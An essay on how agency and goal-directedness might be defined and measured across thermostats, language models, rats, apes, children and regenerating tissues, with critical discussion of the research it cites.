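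If we don't know the goal, we can search a range of goals and keep the highest score. But we have to leave out goals about the system's own output, because any system that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore be pointless, and it would be better to score the bug-fixing agent on the state of the code.

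A high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system wants that outcome for its own sake. Suppose the traveller's bookings affect whether she reaches Lisbon only by getting her a ticket. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases she must score at least as high for having the ticket as for reaching Lisbon. This lets us look for evidence of a distant goal in what happens tomorrow. But to find out whether she wants the ticket only for the journey, we need an experiment, like the one with the ice, in which the ticket no longer gets her to Lisbon.

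Comparing scores is also risky. Ten choices like the mouse's can score at most 10 bits, so a system can score higher on a longer task without pursuing a goal any more strongly. Two almost identical policies can also score very differently if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

### Willingness and ability in language models

A system can also score low because it is trying hard and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been given:

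GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated heights just as carefully during the larger task.

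If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17.4 and the model's real ones 16.6, the score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

Most models did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most then arranged the blocks badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

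The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four main tasks. This order also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property of the model and not a quirk of one task.

The word "willingness" could mislead, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals instead, much as a tired animal saves energy. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the small tasks. If they don't, it underestimates their ability and makes them look more goal-directed than they are.

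*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans written by newer models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 per cent of its plans, Claude in 3.1 per cent, Kimi in 1.4 per cent and GPT-5.1 in 0.4 per cent. Gemini also mentioned it more often as it got closer to winning. Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plan mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But most of the plans that mentioned it were Gemini's, and the study did not measure ability separately, so the difference may reflect how well Gemini plays rather than the effect of mentioning the objective. A player can also pursue a goal without writing it down.

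A third approach grades how firmly a system holds to its goal. *Defining AI Agents* describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. At level 0, the system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2, it keeps the goal within a single context. This scale measures something different from what Everitt and colleagues measured, since a lazy model may be very hard to redirect. It is closer to what a court would want to know.

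### Looking for the goal inside

If behaviour fits too many goals, it seems natural to look inside the system. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model the whole of a grid as text, and it had to find its way to a goal square.

They first examined the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key on 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

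They then trained *probes*, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. From the activity just before the model started to reason, a probe could identify what was in about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares. It located the model and the goal only roughly, with an average error of less than two squares. After the model had reasoned, probes recovered this map less accurately but were better at predicting the model's next move. They predicted it correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 42 per cent before reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing.

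The map allowed a new test of the model's wrong moves. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the grid as the model represents it, the error is in the map, not in how the model pursues the goal. On average, this was true of 58 per cent of the wrong moves.

The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model uses this map to choose its moves. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87 per cent against 83 per cent, and we would expect the opposite if the decoded map were guiding the model. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several possible squares, though that also makes it easier for a move to count as right. When they altered the model's internal activity directly, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once,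 which is close to showing it a different grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that systems contain goals that researchers could find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This shows that networks can do the same task with very different weights, so a probe made for one network may be useless on another. The result is weaker evidence against Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of a single network while it was working.

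Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the system's surroundings. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain would then represent only "yellow", and we would have to know what is yellow in its world to conclude that it was after cheese. They also cite an experiment by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that tracked how far the animal had got through a task. A probe could find this signal without finding any representation of the goal itself.

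### Missing cheese and competing mice

Rajcic and Søgaard think measures based on behaviour have their own problems. If there is no cheese in the maze, no path is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese scores zero. If the maze instead contains a black hole that every path leads into, we cannot distinguish a mouse that wants to reach it from one that doesn't.

These cases show that a score of zero is only weak evidence that a system has no goal, and MacDermott and colleagues accept this. We can usually avoid the problem by changing the system's surroundings, for example by putting cheese in the maze. We can't do that for the knights who sought the Holy Grail, because nobody can supply a Grail.

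Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always invent another candidate by adding a condition. But the candidates that matter make different predictions, which we can test by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse beforehand, as in the devaluation experiments. No finite set of experiments will rule out every candidate, but the same is true of hypotheses in any science.

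MEG is harder to apply when agents interact. Suppose two mice are competing for one piece of cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the first should respond differently in each case. Each mouse's best choice therefore depends on how the other chooses, but MEG assumes that nothing outside the agent responds strategically. Game theory can handle this, but it requires assumptions about what the mice know of each other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious limitation for a general theory, because animals, people and software agents rarely act alone.

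Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But anyone who uses the same formula, goal and options for the mouse that is right 75 per cent of the time will get the same measure of fit, 0.19 bits.

### The thermostat in different frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from the three conditions of 2009 and split the one about norms into having a goal and adapting to reach it. They then argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on the frame, as the thermostat illustrates.

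We have to choose the system's boundary. For a thermostat, we can include only the box on the wall, or add the boiler, or also add the owner who turns the dial. Changing the setting from 20 degrees to 5 is something the system does, rather than something that happens to it, only if we include the owner.

To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, Abel and colleagues rely on a test from Kenton and colleagues. Its result depends on which variables we put in the causal model. We find an agent if the model includes the designers, but not if it leaves them out, because then replacing the boiler with a cooler has no effect on the wiring.

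A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of sending that signal. We need a principle to dismiss this goal as trivial, such as the exclusion of goals about a system's own output in maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Which goals count as trivial may depend on the principle we choose.

A thermostat changes its output when the room gets cold, but it always follows the same rule. It therefore counts as adaptive only if adaptation can be a change in output without a change in the rule.

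Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They themselves suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain, and by that standard a frame that separates the thermostat from the kitchen sink is better than one that treats them as a single system. They also say that they have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically or formally proved their claim. Still, the examples make it hard to deny that a verdict on the thermostat is incomplete until we specify the frame.

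### Moving between frames

Speed depends on a frame too, and we can still measure it. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Physics has a rule for converting one speed to the other. Observers on the train and beside the track also agree on some facts, such as how quickly the passenger is catching up with someone further along the carriage.

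Agency has no general rules like this yet, but a simple case shows what one would do. Suppose we check a thermostat only when the room is at 12 degrees. The owner has set the dial to 20 on 75 per cent of these occasions and to 5 on the rest. One observer can see the dial and assumes that the goal is whatever temperature it shows. The boiler is on whenever the dial is at 20 and off whenever it is at 5, so this observer's score is 1 bit. Another observer can't see the dial and assumes that the goal is always 20 degrees. The boiler fits that goal only 75 per cent of the time, so this observer's score is 0.19 bits. The two observers don't really disagree, because once the first knows that the second is ignoring the dial, the first can calculate the second's score without looking at the thermostat again.

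General rules would have to do this for every part of a frame, including the boundary and what counts as adapting. Each frame would need a description complete enough that two people using it would get the same answer. The rules would then have to let us predict how a score changes when, for example, we move the boiler inside the boundary, which we could check by experiment. They would also have to identify what stays the same in every acceptable frame, and exclude frames in which everything is an agent.

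A few partial results already exist. MEG does not change if we double every reward. The theorem about the traveller's ticket is a partial rule for changing variables. It guarantees that her score for the ticket is at least as high as her score for Lisbon, but doesn't specify how much higher. In Jiang's work on boundaries, the average reward that a given policy earns from the start stays fixed.

Until somebody extends these results, we can compare two scores only if they come from the same frame and the same kind of task. For example, we can rank language models by how carefully they measure blocks. Common Agent Theory would need one scale of agency that covers a thermostat, a rat and a language model, and we don't have that yet.

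## Fitting the theory to people

The traveller planning her trip to Lisbon is an agent on almost any definition, so a unified theory has to cover her. It is less clear whether a theory that starts with feedback loops can do so by adding parts. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares great apes with children, has worked out in detail what those parts might be and when our ancestors acquired them.

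### Tomasello's four kinds of agency

In *The Evolution of Agency*, Tomasello distinguishes four kinds of agency and links each to a group of our ancestors. Early vertebrates were goal-directed agents, early mammals were intentional agents, early apes were rational agents, and early humans could also share their agency with one another. All four kinds work by feedback control, but they differ in what the feedback controls.

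*Goal-directed agency* is control over action, and Tomasello's living example is a lizard. As emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains, a nematode worm moves along and food either enters its mouth or doesn't, whereas a lizard has to leave its hiding place, pick out one insect and chase it while watching for predators. The lizard makes one go-or-stop decision at a time. It keeps adjusting to prey that move unpredictably, which is the evidence that it has a goal.

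Tomasello traces agency back to reptiles and does not count the first single-celled organisms as agents. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that there is no reason to start as late as reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Feedback can't distinguish lizards from *E. coli*, because the bacterium uses it too.

*Intentional agency* adds an executive tier, which supervises perception and action. An animal with this tier can imagine two actions, compare their likely results and hold back an impulse. Tomasello describes a squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch and looks from the nut to the trunk and back, as if comparing a jump with a climb.

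Rats provide better evidence than a squirrel's glances, which prove little by themselves. A rat sometimes pauses at a junction in a maze and turns its head towards one path and then the other, which psychologists call *vicarious trial and error*. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, rodents do this when a choice is hard and stop once a simple rule such as "turn left" is enough. *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony* describes an experiment in which the pauses appeared when the researchers moved the reward to the other arm of the maze.

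In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from brain cells that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat paused at a fork, cells for places further along one path fired, and then cells for places along the other. This is more direct evidence of imagining options than success on the devaluation test, which a program with stored predictions can pass.

*Rational agency* adds another tier, which monitors the executive one. An ape with this tier can notice that it is unsure and also work out why. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes experiments with food hidden in one of two tubes. Apes that had seen where the food was hidden chose at once, while the others usually bent down to look inside first. Later experiments count against the explanation that apes simply search whenever they can't see food. Apes that had heard the food rattle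 in a tube did not look inside, and apes that found one tube empty chose the other without checking it.

Chimpanzees also change their minds selectively. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) found that chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the evidence against it was weaker and switched when it was stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports a further experiment with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a location after seeing food there through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. The chimpanzees switched more often than when the screen was clear. The picture undermined the reason for the first choice but gave no evidence that the other location held food, so the chimpanzees must have kept some record of what their first choice was based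 on.

The evidence for logical inference in apes is weaker. In one task, each of two pairs of cups hides one piece of food, and one cup is opened. If it is empty, the food must be in its partner, so the ape should stay with that pair. If it contains food, the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch 66 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, chimpanzees switched in 52 per cent of trials when the opened cup was empty and 85 per cent when it contained food. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* found a smaller difference in a mixed group of apes, which switched in 60 and 69 per cent of trials respectively.

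*Shared agency* adds feedback between individuals. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* (Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2026) suggests that shared agency evolved in two steps. About two million years ago, early humans began to obtain large game together, which favoured those who could form a joint goal and hold each other to it. From around 130,000 years ago, larger groups used social norms to regulate members who did not all know each other.

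Most of the behavioural evidence comes from three-year-olds. They are more likely to announce that they are leaving a game if they have committed to playing it, and they protest more when a partner leaves abruptly. They also apply norms to themselves. When researchers told them "We are Duke!" and asked them to set up a tea party, the children copied an adult's choice of cup more often if the adult presented it as Duke's way rather than as a personal preference.

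Li and colleagues contrast this with chimpanzees hunting monkeys, where they say each chimpanzee is trying to catch the monkey for itself. Christophe Boesch, who watched chimpanzees hunt in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, thought they took different roles, with some driving the monkeys and others blocking their escape.

### From living animals to ancestors

Researchers can't test early mammals, so they compare living species. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* gives the rule: if two living species share an ability, their last common ancestor probably had it too.

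The rule fails when an ability has evolved more than once. Tomasello thinks crows and parrots almost certainly evolved executive control separately from mammals, and leaves them out of the sequence. But if it evolved separately in birds, it may also have evolved more than once among mammals. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the further assumption that distantly related species have evolved the same general abilities, as birds and bats both evolved wings. A crow and an ape might pass the same test in different ways.

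Chimpanzees may also be a poor guide to our ancestors because, as Moll points out in *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, they have had at least six million years to change since our lines separated. The common ancestor might have had an early form of shared intentionality that chimpanzees later lost, as snakes lost their legs. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* replies that the ancestor was more like a chimpanzee than a human, and surely had no language or cooking. This is a good defence of the comparison for language, but it doesn't settle how well the ancestor cooperated.

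The order of the sequence is also doubtful. In *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control*, Santacà, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) taught reptiles to enter an opaque tube from the end to get food, then replaced it with a transparent one. The animals had to keep using the end rather than head straight for the food and bump into the side. Eight bearded dragons succeeded in 41 per cent of trials and 24 tortoises in 28 per cent. These low scores fit Tomasello's contrast between reptiles and mammals. But bony fish often do about as well as birds and mammals on such tests, so self-restraint did not simply originate with mammals.

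*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* argues against the popular idea that brains evolved by adding new structures on top of old ones. This does not refute Tomasello, because his tiers are kinds of control, and a brain could acquire a new tier by reorganising the structures it already had, without adding new ones.

A theory of agents can still hold if some of its history is wrong. If fish turned out to have an executive tier, Tomasello's dates would be wrong, but there would still be an important difference between animals that compare options before acting and animals that don't.

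### Plans as commitments

A rat compares two routes at a junction in a few seconds, but the traveller has to stick to a decision for three months. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman explained how she does this.

Bratman argued that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Suppose the traveller wants to fly just as much as she wants to take the train. Once she decides to fly, she doesn't keep reconsidering the choice, and she can make other decisions on the assumption that she will be on that flight.

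Her plan is also incomplete, because in March she doesn't need to decide how to get to the airport. But the plan means she has to decide later, since it would be irrational to intend to fly and never arrange to get there. The plan also rules out some options. If a friend invites her to dinner on the evening of the flight, she can decline without reconsidering the trip to Lisbon.

Bratman argues that people need such commitments because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate, both with others and with their own later actions. The neighbour can agree to feed the cat only if the dates are fairly firm. An agent that could instantly calculate the best action at every step, as in the Bellman equation, would have much less use for plans. But the traveller still needs to reconsider her plan if the airline goes on strike.

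### Belief-desire-intention software

Bratman helped turn this account into a design for software. In 1988, he and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed that a program with limited time should use its existing plans to filter out incompatible options. In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the best-known version of the *belief-desire-intention* design. They gave it a formal logic and connected it to working systems, including systems for diagnosing faults on the Space Shuttle and managing air traffic at Sydney airport.

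The program repeats a cycle. It lists the options that recent events have created, selects some of them and adds these to its intentions. It then carries out a step, takes in new events and drops any intentions it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Rao and Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment:

| Commitment | When the program drops an intention |
|---|---|
| Blind | Only when it believes it has succeeded |
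| Single-minded | When it believes it has succeeded or cannot succeed |
| Open-minded | When it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal |

A blindly committed traveller would keep trying to get to Lisbon even if all transport there stopped. If the only reason for the trip was to see a friend, and the friend moved to Paris, a single-minded traveller would still go to Lisbon, but an open-minded one would change her plans.

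In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested how much agents gain by committing to their plans. Their simulated agents scored points by reaching holes in a grid before the holes disappeared. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's claim that a limited agent can gain by not reconsidering, but it also shows that the gain depends on how fast the agent's surroundings change, which he had not measured. The programmers had built the commitment in, however, so the result does not show that software develops intentions of its own.

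Much of Bratman's account carried over to machines. The programs keep intentions separate from goals, fill in a plan's details as they go and persist until something gives them a reason to stop. But in the working systems, a belief was a simple entry in a database, such as "valve 3 is open", and an intention was a stack of unfinished procedures. Programmers usually wrote the plans beforehand, so the software chose among plans but didn't invent them. The machine version also left out the idea that an agent with incoherent plans is making a mistake by its own standards. The traveller can see that she has double-booked herself and feel foolish, but when a program makes the same mistake, the programmer usually has to find the bug.

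### The sense of agency

The traveller feels that she is the one clicking the button, and nothing in this software corresponds to that feeling. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines the feeling as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world.

The leading explanation is the *comparator model*. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the resulting sensory input. It then compares the prediction with the actual input. If they match, the person experiences the movement as their own.

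On the comparator model, the brain compares the predicted result of an action with the actual result, whereas a heater compares a reading with its target temperature. A darts player who knows as she lets go that the dart will miss gets the result she predicts but not the one she wants, so on this model she should still feel that she threw it. Haggard raises the difficulty that a perfect match leaves no signal, so it is unclear what produces a positive feeling of control.

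This feeling is hard to measure by asking people whether they pressed a key, because they nearly always know. In 2002 Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras tried an indirect method. Participants watched a rotating clock hand and pressed a key when they liked. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks they reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key, and in others where it had been when they heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with those from trials that had only a keypress or only a tone.

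When the keypress caused the tone, people judged the press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed to last about 189 milliseconds instead of 250. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, they judged the twitch to be 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed to last about 308 milliseconds. Haggard and his colleagues called the shortening *intentional binding*.

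Part of the effect arises after the action. In a later experiment that Haggard describes, the tone followed only some of the keypresses. When a tone was likely, people judged that they had pressed the key later even on trials without one, so they must have been predicting it. When a tone was less likely, the shift occurred only if it sounded, so the tone must have changed how they perceived an action they had already made.

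Other researchers doubt that binding measures intention at all. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) lists causality, predictability and attention among the other possible sources of binding. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that binding also occurred when a machine pressed the key. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button. Binding was equally strong whether people made the movement themselves or only watched it, as long as they saw and heard the same things.

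Haggard cites a meta-analysis in which people showed binding when they watched somebody else act, but significantly less than when they acted themselves. Binding is also weaker when people act under coercion. Believing that one event caused another probably accounts for much of the effect, and acting voluntarily may add to it. Kong notes that binding and people's own reports of control are often uncorrelated, so binding is a poor guide to how much control a particular person feels.

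Feeling in control is also different from being in control. After some frontal lobe injuries, a patient's hand may reach for nearby objects and use them while the patient experiences the movement as involuntary. Some people with psychosis feel that they control events they do not influence. Even a healthy person who presses a disconnected lift button just before the doors close may feel that the press closed them.

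The tests and measures of goal pursuit concern actual control. Contingency degradation, for example, tests whether a rat changes its behaviour when its presses stop making a difference, however pressing feels to the rat. A theory of agents can explain such behaviour without explaining the sense of agency, but it should make clear which of the two it explains. Even a complete account of the comparator would not explain what the traveller is trying to achieve.

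### More layers or a different kind

Moll rejects the *additive* view that a person is the same general kind of agent as a rat, with more layers of control. Moll prefers the *transformative* view that sharing goals and knowledge with others changes how people think about everything, including problems they face alone.

In Moll's example, a peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow tube and floats up if you add water. Some apes work this out, but most children under six do not. The task doesn't seem to involve cooperation, yet when Moll gave it to four-year-olds, many asked the adult for advice, and some were apparently reluctant to use water because they might spill it. When Moll added teaching cues, the children's success rate rose from 8 to 67 per cent. Moll concludes that children and apes do not share the same practical reasoning. The results do show that children approach the task socially,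 but children could also have an ape-like ability to solve problems and not use it here because they worry about spilling water.

In *Response to Commentators*, Tomasello accepts much of Moll's point. He agrees that shared intentionality is not just an additional skill and repeats that it "changed everything". This fits his layers if a new layer can alter the ones below it. His account of childhood also makes it unlikely that the layers simply stack. *Agency and Cognitive Development* (Tomasello, 2024) places both intentional and joint agency at 9 to 12 months, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking at three to four years. Children therefore begin to share goals well before they can monitor their own thinking, although that ability supposedly evolved first.

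Language and reasons strengthen the case for transformation. If a friend asks the traveller why she is flying, she can give a reason, and the friend can persuade her that it is a bad one. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* found that apes were more likely to double-check a choice when physical evidence conflicted with it, whereas young children responded more to disagreement from a peer. Other people's opinions already affect how young children decide what to believe.

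Norms are harder to fit into a feedback account. We can describe protest as an error signal that corrects a partner's behavior, but this explains how people enforce a rule, not why someone would follow it when nobody is watching. Li and colleagues think that people also want to see themselves as meeting the group's standards.

We could test whether someone follows a rule *as a rule* much as psychologists test for habits. Suppose a child always says goodbye before leaving a game. If the child stops once nobody can complain, the goal was to avoid complaints. If the child continues, the behaviour may be a habit. To check, we could announce that the group has dropped the rule. A child who was following it as a rule should then stop, while a habit should persist for a time. This method of changing one thing and watching the behaviour would still work even if rats turned out to have nothing like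 this attitude to rules.

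## Fitting the theory to cells and tissues

Children, apes and rats control their behaviour with a brain, but cells have no nervous system, so they test how simple a system a theory of agents can cover. *E. coli* has already posed problems for several definitions, and tissues pose more. When a salamander loses part of a leg, the cells at the wound regrow the missing part and then stop, even though each cell is far shorter than a leg.

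### Levin's programme

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks that groups of cells like these are agents, and that biologists should study them with methods from the behavioural sciences. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. They say a system has a goal whenever tools designed for goals, such as control theory, let us predict and control it well. This is close to the intentional stance, but it requires control as well as prediction. They accept that detecting an agent depends on the observer's skill and that observers can get it wrong.

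To qualify as an agent, a system must at least keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. A thermostat does both, so Levin and Resnik count it as an agent, but a lump of granite does neither.

Each agent has what they call a *cognitive light cone*, a term adapted from physics, where a light cone is the region of space and time that light from an event can reach. An agent's cone covers the states it works to correct. The thermostat's cone is tiny because the device responds only to the current temperature of one room. The cone of *E. coli* covers the cell's immediate surroundings and a few seconds. The traveller's stretches from her home to Lisbon and from March to June. The cone's size depends on the size of the agent's goals, not on how far the agent can see. A camera that could see to the horizon but only had to keep its own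 lens clean would have a very small cone.

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, an earlier statement of Levin's programme, proposes that evolution enlarged these cones step by step, from simple homeostasis through memory and anticipation to goals for a whole body. Gap junctions connect many cells in a body. They are small channels that let ions and other signals pass directly between cells. Levin and Resnik think that cells joined this way share a record of what has happened to them and so come to act as one larger agent.

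Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, suggests how to tell whether such a group is more of an agent than its parts. If each part changes only when the change immediately relieves its own strain, the group will get stuck in any arrangement that every small change would make worse. But if experience alters the connections between the parts so that the group can pass through a worse arrangement to reach a better one, the whole has gained agency. Similarly, a dog shows more agency when it walks away from the valley to get around a wall. Watson acknowledges that the answer depends on what we count as the parts.

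Levin and Resnik also sort systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. You have to alter a clock's mechanism, but you can reset a thermostat by turning its dial, train a horse with rewards, and persuade a person with an argument. Levin and Resnik think only experiments can show where a tissue belongs in this series, and they favour whichever method gets the largest result for the least effort.

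### Resetting a flatworm and regrowing a leg

Planarians are small flatworms that regenerate extremely well. According to Scientific American, if you tear one in half, the head grows a new tail and the tail grows a new head, and after a week you have two healthy worms.

Levin's group found a way to change what the worms grow, as Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) describe in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*. The researchers used a dye to show the pattern of voltages across a worm's cells, then altered the pattern with a drug that lets ions cross cell membranes. The treated worms still looked normal, with one head, and genes typical of heads were active only at that end. But when the researchers cut these worms up, the middle pieces grew a head at each end. These two-headed worms went on producing two-headed worms when the researchers cut them again.

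This is good evidence that the tissue stores something like a set point. Before the cut, treated and untreated worms have the same anatomy, but the dye shows which is set to grow two heads. The target is therefore separate from the present state, just as a room can stay at 18.3 degrees while its heater is set to 20.

However, there is a simpler description. The tissue may have two stable electrical states, and the drug may push it from one to the other. A light switch also stays where you put it, though it has no goal. The goal-based description does better only if the cells can reach the target in more than one way. Newts provide evidence that some cells can. When newt cells are abnormally large, they still build kidney tubules of the usual shape. Normally several cells form the tube together, but a single giant cell can form one by bending around itself.

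Levin and Resnik's other example is the regrowth of a frog's leg. Adult frogs do not normally regrow a lost leg. Nirosha Murugan and colleagues treated the stump with a mixture of drugs for 24 hours, and the frogs then regrew much of the leg over a year and a half. The researchers didn't have to direct the growth of each bone and nerve. When a small intervention produces such a large result, Levin and Resnik take it as a sign that someone has found the right level at which to deal with a system.

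The ratio isn't enough by itself, because a dropped match can burn down a forest. Unlike the fire, the leg grows towards a particular shape. A better test would be to remove part of the new leg while it is growing and see whether the remaining cells replace the missing part.

Training a tissue would be stronger evidence than resetting it. In computer models of gene networks, researchers have paired a signal that had no effect on an output with a signal that did. Afterwards the first signal affected the output on its own, much as a bell came to make Pavlov's dogs salivate. Results from living cells are less convincing. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which Chis-Ciure and Levin cite, found clear limits and some failures to replicate in experiments on learning in single-celled organisms, including *E. coli*. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that such experiments are difficult, but remain optimistic.

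### Measuring search against chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a way to score cells, worms and people on one scale. They treat reaching a goal as a search and compare its cost with that of searching blindly:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

Suppose you are at the closed end of a corridor and the exit is 100 steps away. If you toss a coin before each step to decide whether to go forward or back, you will need 10,000 steps on average. Walking straight to the exit takes 100 steps, so the ratio is 100 and K is 2. A score of 0 means the search is no better than chance, and each extra point means it is ten times as efficient.

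Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. They estimate that it would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times the cell's length, by wandering at random, and 100 seconds by following the signal. That makes K about 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random movement halves the wandering time, which lowers K by 0.3. The estimate for following the signal matters more, because these amoebae usually crawl several times more slowly than it implies. At 10 micrometres a minute, K would be about 1.4 to 1.5.

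K doesn't correct for the difficulty of the task in this example, although Chis-Ciure and Levin write that it does so automatically. If the food is ten times further away, a random wanderer needs about 100 times as long to reach it, while a cell that crawls straight needs only ten times as long. The cell's K therefore rises by a whole point, even though the cell behaves in the same way.

Their other example is planarians in water containing barium chloride, which blocks some of the channels that carry ions into and out of cells. Within 72 hours, about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads. New growth appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water, the worms lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within 24 hours. In the tolerant heads, about 2,700 genes, out of 138,026 sequences,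 were either more or less active than usual.

To estimate the cost of a blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worms took 37 days, which gives a K of about 21.

Nobody knows whether ten is the right number of genes, and the result depends almost entirely on that number. The table below shows the result for other numbers.

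| Genes that must change together | Possible combinations | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.6 |
| 10 (published estimate) | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 21 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 44 |

If a million different combinations worked equally well, K would fall by another 6 points. If each correct change helped a little by itself, the 100,000 cells could test every gene separately in one 30-hour cycle. A searcher that kept whatever helped might then finish before the worm, which would make K negative. K is at least 21, as Chis-Ciure and Levin say, only if at least ten genes have to change together and very few combinations work.

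They recognise that K is only as good as its baseline, and they argue that the measure's advantage is that it makes researchers state their assumptions. That is useful for comparing two amoebae on the same task, but it doesn't make a worm's 21 comparable with an amoeba's 2, because one baseline counts combinations of genes and the other counts seconds of crawling. A high score also doesn't show that a system has a goal. A stone that rolls straight down a slope would get a good score too, because it reaches the bottom much sooner than one that moves at random.

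### DiFrisco and Gawne against Ball

DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that any of this requires the concept of agency. In *Biological agency*, they conclude that there is no evidence the concept can advance experimental research. In their view, a simple organism's goals are adaptations produced by natural selection, and feedback mechanisms at several scales explain how the organism achieves them, so adding that it acted "because of its agency" explains nothing further. They also think we can't test whether an organism sets its own goals unless it can report its thoughts.

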